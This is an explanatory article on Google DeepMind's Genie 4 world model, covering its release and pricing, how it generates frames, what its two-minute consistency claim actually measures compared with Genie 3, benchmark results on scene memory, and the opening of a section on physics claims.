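# Genie 4's two-minute consistency, physics and human motion

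## What is Genie 4, and how does it generate a world frame by frame?

Genie 4 is an AI model from Google DeepMind that generates a moving scene, which a user can travel through and change while it runs. Researchers call this kind of system a world model, meaning one that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Google DeepMind (2025) defined world models similarly when it announced the previous version, Genie 3. It gave training AI agents as a main reason for building them, since an agent can practise in a simulated world without limit.

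In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gangwar (2026) reported that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3, and that it simulates physics and human movement more realistically. Both claims come from Google, and their significance depends largely on how the model generates a scene.

A session begins with a text description or an image. Many of the sample prompts in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's public web page, have two parts, one for the environment and one for a "character" within it. The character can be an object, such as an empty rowboat on a lily pond or a watermelon on a stone plinth. The user then moves with the keyboard and mouse, and can type further instructions at any point to change the weather, move the camera or add people and objects, with the scene continuing from where it was. Genie 4 also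 generates sound as it runs, from background noise to characters' speech, which no earlier Genie model did. The demonstration videos record live sessions, but DeepMind has shortened them, so viewers cannot tell from them how long a scene stayed consistent.

### Release and access

*Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the announcement on 27 October 2026. Genie 4 was then a research preview available only to Google's trusted testers. According to Gangwar, Google planned to extend access in the following weeks to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid consumer plan, and to early-access partners of the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, which let outside developers use Google's models.

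On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers can now use the model. Subscribers reach it through Project Genie, a web prototype that ran Genie 3 when it opened to American Ultra subscribers in January (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). AI Pro subscribers can join a waiting list, according to extracts from Google's post in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item.

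Developers got access a day later, as Google announced in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). This release looks broader than the one Google planned in October for selected partners. There is no free tier. Developers on the three paid tiers can run two, five or ten sessions at once, depending on the tier, at about $6.05 per minute of generated video. These terms come from 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese report based on Google's posts, its developer documents and the trade press.

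Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie*, written for the Genie 3 version, lists the W, A, S and D keys for movement, the spacebar for jumping or rising, and the arrow keys for turning the camera. We can safely infer that Genie 4 keeps the same layout, since Deutscher also describes keyboard controls for the camera's position and angle.

### The generation loop

Genie 4 generates each new frame, or short group of frames, from earlier frames and the latest inputs. Engineers also call this autoregressive generation. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) compares Genie 3's version of this process to a large language model, which picks the next word based on the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats.

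DeepMind has not published the steps Genie 4 uses to generate each frame. The sequence below is inferred from common practice in the field and from Genie 2, DeepMind's 2024 model, which ran a diffusion model on compressed frames.

1. An encoder network compresses the past frames into latent frames. A latent frame is a compressed numerical version of one or more video frames, on which the model computes. The saving is large: a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds about 2.8 million numbers. Frames that the model generated itself already exist in latent form, so during a session only a user's starting image needs encoding.
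2. The system adds the latest action, such as a key press, and the text currently in force. Together with the earlier latent frames and actions, these form the context, meaning everything that the model can use when it generates the next frame.
3. The model generates the next latent frame from the context.
4. A decoder network turns that latent frame back into pixels, which go to the user's screen.
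5. The system appends the new latent frame to the context.
6. The loop returns to step 2 with whatever the user has pressed or typed in the meantime.

In mathematical terms, step 3 draws a sample from a probability distribution:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ, c)

Here t numbers the steps of the loop, and xₜ is the latent frame that the model is about to generate. The terms x₁…xₜ₋₁ are the latent frames before it, a₁…aₜ are the user's actions up to and including the latest one, and c is the text or image prompt. The letter p stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". The whole expression is therefore the probability of each possible next frame, given everything that has happened so far. Multiplying these terms together gives the probability of an entire session of n steps:

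p(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ, c) = p(x₁ | a₁, c) × p(x₂ | x₁, a₁, a₂, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁, a₁…aₙ, c)

The formula needs two small changes to describe Genie 4. Users can type new instructions during a session, so c can change over time and would be more exactly written as cₜ. The model also probably cannot use every earlier frame. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 generates over a rolling window, which would replace x₁…xₜ₋₁ with the most recent k frames, xₜ₋ₖ…xₜ₋₁. Google has not published the value of k.

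The action terms make the world interactive, unlike a film. Google DeepMind (2024) demonstrated their effect with Genie 2 by starting several runs from the same frame and having a human player take different actions in each, which made the runs diverge. Chance also affects the result, because the formula describes a distribution of possible frames and the model has to pick one. If a prompt mentions a cottage but not the colour of its door, the model generates some colour, perhaps green, when the door first comes into view. The model doesn't add that colour to a list of facts about the cottage, so the door stays green only if the frames that show it, or later frames that carry the information forward, are still in the context and the model uses them properly.

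Step 3 probably uses diffusion. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real frames and having the network estimate the clean frame. To generate a frame, the network starts with pure noise and removes it over several passes, each guided by the context, until a clean latent frame remains. Genie 2 worked this way, but DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 4 does.

### Video clips and game engines

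An ordinary video generator has an easier task than Genie 4 because it receives all its instructions before generation starts. In the workflow described in Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, for instance, a developer sends a prompt, receives a finished clip, and can then ask for changes. A clip model can therefore generate its frames together, sampling from p(x₁…xₙ | c), where c is the instructions, so what frame 200 must show can influence frame 10. If a character must end up on a bridge, the opening frames can include a road that leads to one. (Google's guide does not explain whether Omni Flash works this way.) When Genie 4 generates frame 10, however, the user has not yet pressed the key that will determine frame 200, and by the time they press it, frame 10 has already been on the screen.

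A game engine also responds to a player in real time, but it keeps a record of the scene separate from the picture. According to 雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a Chinese technical analysis of the launch, an engine usually stores variables for each object, updates positions, speeds and contacts using the rules of dynamics, and only then draws the result. For a falling ball with height h and upward velocity v, the engine subtracts 9.8 × Δt from v (gravity, in metres and seconds) and then adds v × Δt to h at every tick of length Δt. The ball keeps falling when the camera points elsewhere, because h and v do not depend on the camera.

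A purely frame-by-frame model does not store the ball's height, h. Recent frames only show or imply it, and the model generates the ball's next position based on how footage of falling things tends to continue. Genie 3 worked without a stored scene. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* contrasts it with NeRF and Gaussian splatting, which depend on existing 3D data. Genie 4 also seems to work without a stored scene. According to 凤凰网, it builds no lasting 3D asset, and a user cannot re-enter a world after its session ends.

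### The time available for each frame

Genie 4 generates video at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), according to Google. Two secondary sources, 凤凰网 and Kárník (2026), in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, a Czech report on the developer release, give the frame rate as 24 frames per second. The billing rates that 凤凰网 quotes, 240 tokens per frame and 5,760 tokens per second, also work out to 24 frames per second. Genie 3 had the same resolution and frame rate, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a conference talk, so any gain in realism has not come from more pixels or a higher frame rate.

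At 24 frames per second, the system has about 42 milliseconds per frame, on average, to do all the work of the loop. If the model used diffusion with, for example, four passes per frame, each pass would get about 10 milliseconds at most, with no time left for decoding. Generating frames in groups would allow more time per step. A model that produced four frames per step would have about 167 milliseconds for each step, but a key press that arrived just after a step had begun would have to wait for the next one.

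Genie 4 produces frames at a rate of one every 42 milliseconds, but users notice a considerably longer delay. 凤凰网, citing Google's implementation guide via the trade site Unite.AI, reports that the world responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (roughly 5 to 12 frames) on a fast connection. A typed change takes one to two seconds to appear (24 to 48 frames). The controls stutter noticeably if the network round trip adds more than 150 milliseconds, and Google currently runs the service only from data centres in the United States. These delays include network travel time, so they cannot be used to work out how many frames Genie 4 generates at each step.

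The time limit also constrains what a typed instruction can do. As 雷峰网 points out, the model cannot regenerate the whole history for each new instruction, and has to continue from the context it already has. If a user asks for snow, the model adds it from that moment on, to a scene it had been generating without snow.

### What DeepMind has disclosed

| Technical fact | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
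| Resolution | 720p | Google |
| Frame rate | 24 frames per second | 凤凰网, Kárník |
| Picture format | 16:9 landscape only | 凤凰网 |
| Generation method | Frame by frame over a rolling window, with no lasting 3D asset | 凤凰网 |
| Links to other models | Gemini Omni for realistic appearance and behaviour; other Gemini models for reasoning | Google DeepMind |
| Text during a session | Accepted as captions while the scene runs; the route into the network is undisclosed | Google DeepMind, 雷峰网 |
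| Type and size of network, training data | Undisclosed | |
| Compression into latent frames, use of diffusion, passes per frame | Undisclosed | |
| Length of the rolling window | Undisclosed | |

The 240 tokens per frame are a pricing unit, which Google can set without regard to how the network represents a frame. The ratio they imply, 3,840 pixels per token, is therefore not reliable evidence of how much the network compresses each frame.

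Gemini Omni's role is less clear than the table suggests. DeepMind says Omni "anchors" the simulations. Deutscher takes this to mean that Genie 4 relies on Omni, a video generator that Google introduced in May, to make its visual assets realistic, while Gangwar writes more loosely that Genie 4 builds on it. These descriptions fit several possibilities. DeepMind could have started Genie 4's training from a copy of Omni, trained Genie 4 on video that Omni generated, or set Omni to run alongside it during each session. The last would be the hardest to do at 42 milliseconds per frame.

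DeepMind has also not disclosed how Genie 4 keeps track of earlier events as it receives new captions. In one of DeepMind's robotics experiments, Gemini 4 Argon, a large reasoning model, writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text while the simulation runs. 雷峰网 describes an example in which a simulated humanoid robot plays a board game, so each new instruction has to take account of the moves already made. It suggests two ways Genie 4 might keep track of them. The information could be implicit in the visual data that the model carries forward from frame to frame, or the system could maintain a structured record of objects, positions and completed events and feed that record back in. Such a record is possible even without a lasting 3D asset, because a list of which pieces have moved where would need no 3D geometry.

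## What does the two-minute figure measure, and is it twice Genie 3's?

The two-minute figure is most likely a limit on how long a Genie 4 session can run. Many launch reports describe it as how long a scene stays consistent, but Google tells developers that the best part of that period is 45 to 90 seconds. Two minutes is twice the 60-second limit that Google's consumer app set for Genie 3, but not twice the "a few minutes" that DeepMind claimed for Genie 3 itself in 2025.

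### Session limit, memory horizon and scene consistency

Reports on world models often give one number for what are really three different durations:

- The session limit is the longest run that a product allows, whatever state the scene is in at the end.
- The memory horizon is how far back in time the model can still draw on what it generated.
- The duration of scene consistency is how long places, objects and people keep their identity, appearance and position, unless something in the scene changes them.

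Suppose a model has a session limit of 120 seconds and a memory horizon of 20 seconds. The prompt asks for a cottage with a garden, and the session starts in a living room, where the model happens to generate a red armchair. After 10 seconds the user walks out into the garden. At 30 seconds, the last frame that shows the armchair drops out of the context. When the user comes back at 45 seconds, every frame in the context shows the garden. The prompt still calls for a cottage, so the model generates a plausible living room, perhaps with a blue sofa. The session then runs smoothly until the limit. Anyone timing it would record two minutes, although the model lost the room 20 seconds after the user left it.

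In general, if an object was last in view at time s and the user returns at time t, a model with memory horizon M can draw on its earlier frames of the object only if

t − s ≤ M

In the cottage, t − s is 45 − 10 = 35 seconds, which is more than 20. If the user had come back at 25 seconds, the gap would have been 15 seconds and the armchair could have reappeared, though it might still have changed if the model had failed to use the earlier frames properly. If the user had never left the room, the armchair could have lasted the full two minutes, because each new frame would show it and later frames could copy it. So how long a scene stays consistent depends on both the model and where the user goes.

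Some real systems have behaved much like the cottage example, losing what had gone out of view but continuing to run. Willison (2024) tried Oasis, a Minecraft clone that generates each frame from the previous one, and found that looking up at the sky or down at the ground made the model lose the place and create a new world. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, GameNGen, a Google model that simulates the game Doom, loses track of enemies within seconds once they are out of view.

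A session limit also restricts what users can learn about the other two durations. If a product stops at 60 seconds, users can't tell whether the model would have recalled a place after 90.

### Genie 2 and Genie 3

In December 2024, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues claimed in *Genie 2* that the model could generate consistent worlds for up to a minute. They said most of the clips they chose to show lasted 10 to 20 seconds, but this doesn't establish that scenes became inconsistent after 20 seconds.

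Press reports suggest, though, that many Genie 2 simulations lost consistency early. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* called 60 seconds a theoretical limit and reported that Genie 2 often began to hallucinate (generate things that don't belong in the scene) much sooner. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* put Genie 2's memory, which DeepMind had advertised as "long horizon memory", at around 10 seconds in most simulations.

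The Genie 2 clips also came from the full base model. DeepMind had a distilled version, trained to reproduce the base model's output with less computation, which could run in real time but at lower quality. That version is the fairer comparison with Genie 3 and Genie 4, since both run in real time, but the one-minute claim may not hold for it.

For Genie 3, in August 2025, DeepMind gave all three durations separately. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote in *Genie 3* that its worlds remained "largely consistent for several minutes", that its visual memory reached back up to one minute, and that it could support a few minutes of continuous interaction. The Decoder explains the memory figure as how much earlier detail the model takes into account when generating each frame. The example DeepMind published covers a shorter time, with three stills of a generated Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40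 seconds. The same trees appear to the left of the building even though they had gone in and out of view.

It may seem odd that a scene could stay consistent for several minutes when the model's memory covers only one. But every time a place comes back into view, the model generates new frames of it, and the minute starts again. Take a user who walks in circles around a courtyard and passes the same fountain every 40 seconds. After three minutes the fountain could still be the same, because on each lap the model has frames of it that are at most 40 seconds old. A user who stayed away for 90 seconds would have no such guarantee. (Repeated copying has its own problem, as small errors can build up from lap to lap.)

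When Google built Project Genie on Genie 3 in January 2026, it limited each generation to 60 seconds. TechSpot reported that worlds reset at about that point. Rivas and colleagues listed the limit as a known area for improvement in an early research model, along with problems such as imperfect physics. But DeepMind had claimed a few minutes for Genie 3 less than six months earlier.

Google then raised the limit to three minutes on 18 November, the day it opened Genie 4 to subscribers, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). This suggests that the 60-second limit was a product choice and that Genie 3 could already run for longer. Google could also have improved Genie 3 in the meantime, but three minutes is about what DeepMind had originally claimed for it.

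### What Google and the press have reported for Genie 4

On its public web page for Genie 4, under the heading "Limited interaction duration", Google DeepMind writes that the model currently supports "around a minute of continuous interaction". The page does not give a two-minute figure. DeepMind wrote "a few minutes" in the matching sentence of the Genie 3 announcement, so by its own wording, Genie 4 runs for less time than Genie 3 did.

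The two-minute figure comes from press reports and from Google's documentation for developers. The press reports differ on what it measures. 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出Genie 4* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the previous model, and Gangwar's wording is similar. In *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* (2026), 杨 wrote that the length of a single simulation had grown from about one minute to two.

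On launch day, gen-ai.news published both versions of the claim, about half an hour apart. *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reports that the maximum duration of an experience has doubled from one minute to roughly two. *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3. These reports pass on Google's claims, often at second hand, so the number of outlets that repeat a wording is weak evidence that it is correct.

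The developer documentation, as reported by 凤凰网, gives more specific figures. A single session can last at most 120 seconds, but visual coherence and object persistence are best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. A full-length session therefore runs at least 30 seconds past the period in which Google expects the best results, and those last 30 seconds cost a developer about $3 at Google's prices.

A session limit can also serve purposes unrelated to coherence. 凤凰网 reports that closing the web page does not immediately stop Genie 4's generation or Google's charges, and that developers have to end the session with an explicit command. The 120-second limit caps the cost of a forgotten session at about $12.

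DeepMind's "around a minute" is hard to reconcile with a limit of 120 seconds. DeepMind may mean the time for which interaction works well, which would fit the 45 to 90 seconds in the developer guidance. Or the sentence may be out of date. DeepMind has updated the page since launch to announce the wider release, but a passage further down still describes a preview open only to trusted testers, so some older text clearly remains. However, reporters were already writing "two minutes" on launch day, when the older text would have been new, so the first explanation seems somewhat more likely.

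### The figures side by side

At 24 frames per second, 60 seconds is 1,440 frames and 120 seconds is 2,880. DeepMind has confirmed this rate for Genie 3, but for Genie 4 it comes only from press accounts. 凤凰网 reports that developers cannot change the rate, so the conversion should hold for every session. The table leaves out frame counts for Genie 2 because DeepMind's announcement gave no frame rate.

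| Model | Quantity | Value | Frames at 24 per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | Scene consistency | Up to 1 minute | | Parker-Holder and colleagues |
| Genie 2 | Length of most clips shown | 10–20 seconds | | Parker-Holder and colleagues |
| Genie 2 | Memory horizon | About 10 seconds in most simulations | | *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* |
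| Genie 3 | Scene consistency | "A few" or "several" minutes | 4,320 if three minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Memory horizon | Up to 1 minute | 1,440 | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Continuous interaction | A few minutes | 4,320 if three minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie, January 2026 | Session limit | 60 seconds | 1,440 | Rivas and colleagues |
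| Genie 3 in Project Genie, November 2026 | Session limit | 3 minutes | 4,320 | overfeed.news |
| Genie 4 | Session limit for developers | 120 seconds | 2,880 | 凤凰网 |
| Genie 4 | Period of best coherence | First 45–90 seconds | 1,080–2,160 | 凤凰网 |
| Genie 4 | Scene consistency, in press reports | Up to 2 minutes | 2,880 | Gangwar, 凤凰网 |
| Genie 4 | Continuous interaction | Around 1 minute | About 1,440 | Google DeepMind |
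| Genie 4 | Memory horizon | Undisclosed | | |

### What Genie 4 doubles

The best-supported reading is that Google compared session limits, 120 seconds for Genie 4 and 60 for Genie 3 in Project Genie. Both limits come from Google, and the first is exactly twice the second. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3, which presumably means Project Genie. That wording still treats the two minutes as a measure of coherence. Outlets may have turned a session limit into a consistency claim as they repeated it, because if a product stops every session at 60 seconds, it is easy to write that its scenes stay consistent for up to 60 seconds.

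Another possibility is that the memory horizon doubled, from Genie 3's one minute to two. That would match the two-minute figure, but no source gives a memory horizon for Genie 4. Genie 4's rolling window also makes this less likely, because a two-minute window would never have to drop a frame in a 120-second session. The window is therefore probably shorter than the session, unless Google's documentation describes the method only in general terms.

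If the figure means scene consistency, as TechCrunch words it, the comparison with 2025 doesn't work. Two minutes is double Genie 3's duration only if Genie 3 managed one minute, but DeepMind had claimed several, and NeurIPS also described Genie 3 as staying consistent for minutes at a time. If "a few minutes" means three, Genie 4 would need to reach six to double it. DeepMind could have applied a stricter standard to Genie 4, since "largely consistent" allows many small changes, but it has not published a definition or test for either model that would let anyone check.

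As a comparison of session limits, "double Genie 3" was true for only about three weeks. Since 18 November, a Genie 3 session in Project Genie can last 180 seconds, compared with the 120 seconds developers get with Genie 4. Genie 4 could still hold a scene far more steadily through the first minute, so its shorter limit doesn't mean it is worse at keeping a scene consistent.

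## Where does continuity fail, and how can it be tested?

Google acknowledges that Genie 4 can change or lose parts of a scene during a session, but nobody appears to have published how often this happens. The nearest evidence is a November 2026 benchmark that included Genie 3. Genie 3 was good at restoring a place when the camera returned to the same view, but clearly worse when the camera returned from a new angle.

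### Google's own list

Google DeepMind warns on its Genie 4 page that visual details and object permanence "can shift or drift over time". Object permanence means that an object continues to exist, with the same properties, while it is out of view. The drift becomes more noticeable as a session runs longer, after several complex text edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Session length and movement often increase together because exploring takes time, but even over the same minute, walking through a castle is a much harder task for the model than standing still and watching a river.

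Written text is also unreliable. Lettering is often legible only if the opening description contains the words, so a shop sign that the prompt doesn't mention may well be unreadable. One of DeepMind's sample prompts, for an illustrated city street, avoids the problem by banning all lettering, including store signs and posters. Another asks for exactly two axolotls and ends by telling the model not to mix species or add legs. These instructions may reflect failures that the prompt writers had seen, although they could also be habits from other image generators.

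DeepMind adds that Genie 4 can't simulate real-world locations with perfect accuracy. This is a separate problem from drift. If the model puts a café on the wrong corner of a real street and keeps it there for two minutes, the scene is inaccurate but consistent.

### What viewers noticed in the launch footage

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) relays three oddities that viewers pointed out on Hacker News, a technology forum: a castle tower changes from square to round, a motorcyclist gains a helmet, and a second castle appears during a dragon flight.

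The change in the tower is the clearest continuity failure, since nothing in the scene would explain it. It happens between about 0:29 and 0:40 in the video, but DeepMind shortened the sequences, so those 11 seconds could cover a longer part of the session.

In the motorcycle scene, DeepMind's prompt asks for a male driver without a helmet and a female passenger wearing an open-face helmet. If the driver is the rider who gained a helmet, as Popular AI assumes, the model failed to follow the prompt as well as to maintain continuity. It may have transferred a feature from one person to the other because their faces overlap in the shot.

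The second castle is weaker evidence. The prompt mentions only one castle, but it also has the dragon flying at 140 km/h, about 39 metres per second, so new landscape constantly comes into view. A second castle in that new landscape would be an unrequested addition. It would be a continuity error only if it stood where earlier frames had shown empty ground or sky.

These are informal observations of selected clips, so we can't use them to estimate how often Genie 4 fails. Even if half of all sessions contained a visible break, a company that recorded five would have a 97% chance of getting at least one clean clip to publish (1 − 0.5⁵). But DeepMind had a strong incentive to choose good clips, and viewers still found errors in them, which suggests that such errors are not very rare.

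### Hands-on tests

Google has encouraged users to test the memory of its world models. Google Labs' sample worlds in Project Genie include a blue orb that leaves a trail of paint and a mountain path where users can look back for their own footprints in the snow. Both are good tests because the marks depend on what the user did, so the model can't recover them from the prompt.

Genie 3 did not always keep its worlds consistent. *Google’s AI helped me make bad nintendo knockoffs* (Peters, 2026), a January test of Project Genie for The Verge, describes paint trails that vanished and a racetrack that turned to grass. *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, another early hands-on test, found that the model was mostly consistent, although a second mug appeared once when the reporter turned back to one side of a desk.

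Neither reporter could test everything on Google's list. Sessions stopped at 60 seconds, and Rivas and colleagues wrote at the time that the prototype did not yet let users change a running world with text.

Popular AI points to an early-access video in which Tim Simmons of *Theoretically Media* explores Genie 4's scale, consistency and limits of interaction. Access has been much wider since Rivas and Kumar announced the subscriber release on 18 November, so more systematic tests may follow.

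### A revisit test

The basic test of continuity is to look at something, leave, come back and compare. Popular AI suggests putting an object behind a wall, moving away, and checking its location and identity on return. A fuller version could go like this:

1. Start a session and choose an object that the prompt does not mention, such as a mug that the model happened to put on a desk. If the prompt asked for a white mug, the model could generate another white mug without using any earlier frame.
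2. Record the mug for five seconds, to have reference frames.
3. Turn away until no part of the mug is in view, and keep it out of view for a set time, say 30 seconds.
4. Return to the starting view.
5. Score the mug's presence, identity, position and state separately.

| Score | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there exactly one mug? | The mug has gone, or there are two |
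| Identity | Is it the same mug? | A white mug has become blue |
| Position | Is it in the same place? | It has moved from the left of the lamp to the right |
| State | Is it in the condition it should be in? | It was lying on its side and is now upright |

Testing state needs some care, because some things should change while out of view. A candle should burn down, and a bath with the tap running should fill up. The tester has to decide on the right outcome before the session.

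The tester then varies one condition at a time. The time away could be 10, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The path could be a turn on the spot, a walk into the next room and back, or a walk that returns to the desk from the other side. The number of text edits could be none, one or three. Sessions in which the mug never leaves the view would also help. If the mug changes in those too, the model is altering objects that are still in view, and a longer memory alone wouldn't fix that.

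Three paths, four times and three edit counts make 36 combinations, so 30 runs of each would take 1,080 sessions. If every session ran the full two minutes, the total cost would be roughly $13,000 at Google's developer prices.

### How benchmarks score a revisit

Several research groups built automated revisit tests in 2026. The earlier WorldScore (Duan et al., 2025) used videos of about 2 to 10 seconds and assessed camera control but did not include long-range revisits, according to a comparison in *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao et al., 2026).

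Continuity is hard to test because the camera often fails to return to exactly the same place. The marshmallow-castle reporter found that Project Genie's keys often did nothing or sent the character the wrong way, so the character zigzagged across rooms. If the camera ends up half a metre to the left, the pixels won't match even if the model has reproduced the room perfectly. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) therefore reconstructs the scene as a cloud of 3D points, once from the frames before the return and once from those after it, and aligns the two clouds. One part of the score measures how much of the old geometry came back, so a missing tower would lower it. Another part measures how much of the new geometry matches something seen earlier, and an extra mug would lower that.

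A model can also score well by hardly changing the picture at all. If the camera moves slowly, any two frames look alike, whether or not the model remembers anything. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), which reports on a model as well as a test, therefore compares revisit pairs with other pairs of frames that are equally far apart in time but show different places:

memory gain = similarity of revisit pairs − similarity of ordinary pairs

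In a hypothetical example, model A scores 0.90 on revisits and 0.85 on ordinary pairs, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.50. Model A has the higher raw similarity, but its revisit score is only 0.05 above its ordinary-pair score, compared with 0.30 for B, so B gives much better evidence of memory. *R2M-Bench* (2026) makes the same argument and applies a relative measure to seven models in 300 tests, built from 100 scenes and three leave-and-return paths.

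### What the benchmarks found

*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Genie 3. In the part that included Genie 3, each model generated a whole trip from a starting image, a description and a list of actions. In half of the 60 cases, the camera returned to a view it had already shown, and in the other half it looked at the same scene from a new position. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, then compared the first frame with the revisit frame and scored content, appearance and geometry from 0 to 1.

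| Model | Content: same view / new view | Appearance: same view / new view | Geometry: same view / new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.68 / 0.38 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.13 |

Genie 3 had the best average on every measure, but its geometry score fell from 0.82 to 0.52 when the viewpoint was new. A model can return to an old view largely by copying an old frame, but for a new view it has to work out how the same objects would look from somewhere else, including which ones would hide others. Si and colleagues also show two Genie 3 failures in which the camera returned to what looks like a different scene.

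These scores reflect other abilities as well as memory. An automatic check removed videos without recognisable camera movement but did not confirm that the camera had completed the route, so some low scores may reflect poor steering. To separate memory from steering, Si and colleagues ran a second test on the six models with downloadable weights. They gave each model the same recorded footage from scenes built in a game engine and had it generate only the short return. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best average geometry from new viewpoints in this test, although it scored just 0.13 when it had to generate the whole trip. Evidently it could make good use of recorded footage, but not of footage it had generated itself.

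If someone repeated the test on Genie 4, human judges or a different model would be preferable to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Popular AI reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash is also Genie 4's guiding agent, which monitors the frames and plans the next steps, so it could end up scoring scenes it had helped to plan.

Zhou and colleagues tested how nine models, none of them a Genie, handle a camera that leaves and returns several times. Over three left-and-right turns, the average score for objects' appearance fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third, and the score for people's identity fell by 0.217. Steering also got worse with each turn, which caused part of the drop. But when they kept only the environment cases in which the camera had left and returned properly, the scores still fell by 0.135 to 0.152. The same could happen to the courtyard fountain in the Genie 3 example, even though the user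 passes it on every lap.

The nine models' average scores also fell further on all seven measures of static memory when the second turn went up and down instead of left and right. A test that only turns the camera left and back would therefore overstate how well the models remember a static scene.

Zhou and colleagues also included 60 cases in which an event should continue out of view. HY-WorldPlay was best at keeping static content, but scored only 0.294 on these events, while another model, LingBot-World, scored 0.808. The researchers conclude that remembering a static scene and keeping track of a changing one are separate challenges. However, a case scores zero if its event never visibly starts, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of its events. The events that did start therefore averaged about 0.93 (0.294 / 0.317). This suggests that HY-WorldPlay scored low mainly because it failed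 to start events, although the ones it did start may have been easier.

None of these benchmarks includes Genie 4, and most of their videos are too short to test a two-minute claim:

| Benchmark | Revisit cases | Length of video |
|---|---|---|
| SceneMemBench | 660 | 2–60 seconds |
| R2M-Bench | 300 | About 30 seconds |
| WorldMemBench | 260 | About 20–35 seconds |
| WorldRoamBench | 211 | 10–60 seconds |
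| DreamX-World 1.0 | | 10 seconds |

Another 2026 benchmark, MIND, might use longer videos, but sources disagree about their length. Si and colleagues list up to 4,906 frames, or more than three minutes at 24 frames per second, while Zhou and colleagues list 5 to 10 seconds.

### From one minute to two, and to an hour

It is tempting to estimate long-run consistency from short tests. Say that a scene "survives" until its first break, meaning the first time something changes without a cause. If breaks come at a constant rate λ per second, the share of scenes that survive for t seconds is

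S(t) = e^(−λt)

If 90% of scenes survive 60 seconds, the break rate λ is about 0.00176 per second, or one break every nine and a half minutes on average. At that rate, 81% of scenes (0.9²) survive 120 seconds, and about 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰) survive an hour. For 90% of scenes to survive an hour, about 99.8% would have to survive each minute.

A constant failure rate is a strong assumption. Google says that drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, which suggests that the rate rises and that fewer than 81% would reach two minutes. But scenes also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them, such as empty deserts, never break, and that the other half have an 80% chance of surviving each minute. Then 90% survive one minute and 82% survive two, almost the same as before, but 50% survive an hour instead of 0.2%. Tests of one or two minutes could hardly distinguish these two cases, so they are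 a poor basis for claims about an hour.

A small number of runs can mislead too. If a model fails in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs this gives 9.5%, so someone who sees no breaks in 30 Genie 4 sessions still can't rule out a failure rate of about one in ten. SceneMemBench ran Genie 3 on 15 cases for each type of camera path, and even if all 15 had passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a break, which would cost about $3,600 for two-minute Genie 4 sessions.

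## How accurate is Genie 4's physics?

Nobody appears to have published measurements of Genie 4's physics. The events in DeepMind's clips look right, but DeepMind has not compared them with real ones, and no outside group seems to have done so since access opened in November. Tests suggest that other video models often handle familiar events convincingly but get the quantities wrong, for instance by making objects fall too slowly.

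### What DeepMind claims and shows

Google DeepMind says in its launch post that Genie 4 has "advanced physics", and on its public page it describes environments "where objects collide, water flows, and trees sway in the wind". Gangwar reports that Google also claims the model can simulate aerodynamics. 虎嗅网 gives the examples of maple seeds that spin as they fall and silk that billows in the wind. Another clip shows a watermelon bursting.

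These things are hard to simulate. A maple seed spins because of how air flows over its single wing, and in silk every part pulls on the parts around it. But the prompts make two of the clips poor evidence of accuracy. The watermelon prompt specifies "crisp slow motion" but not how slow, so the speed of the fragments can't be checked against a real watermelon. The silk prompt describes cloth that "billows, ripples, and lifts softly", so the model may have generated the motion from that description instead of simulating the wind's effect.

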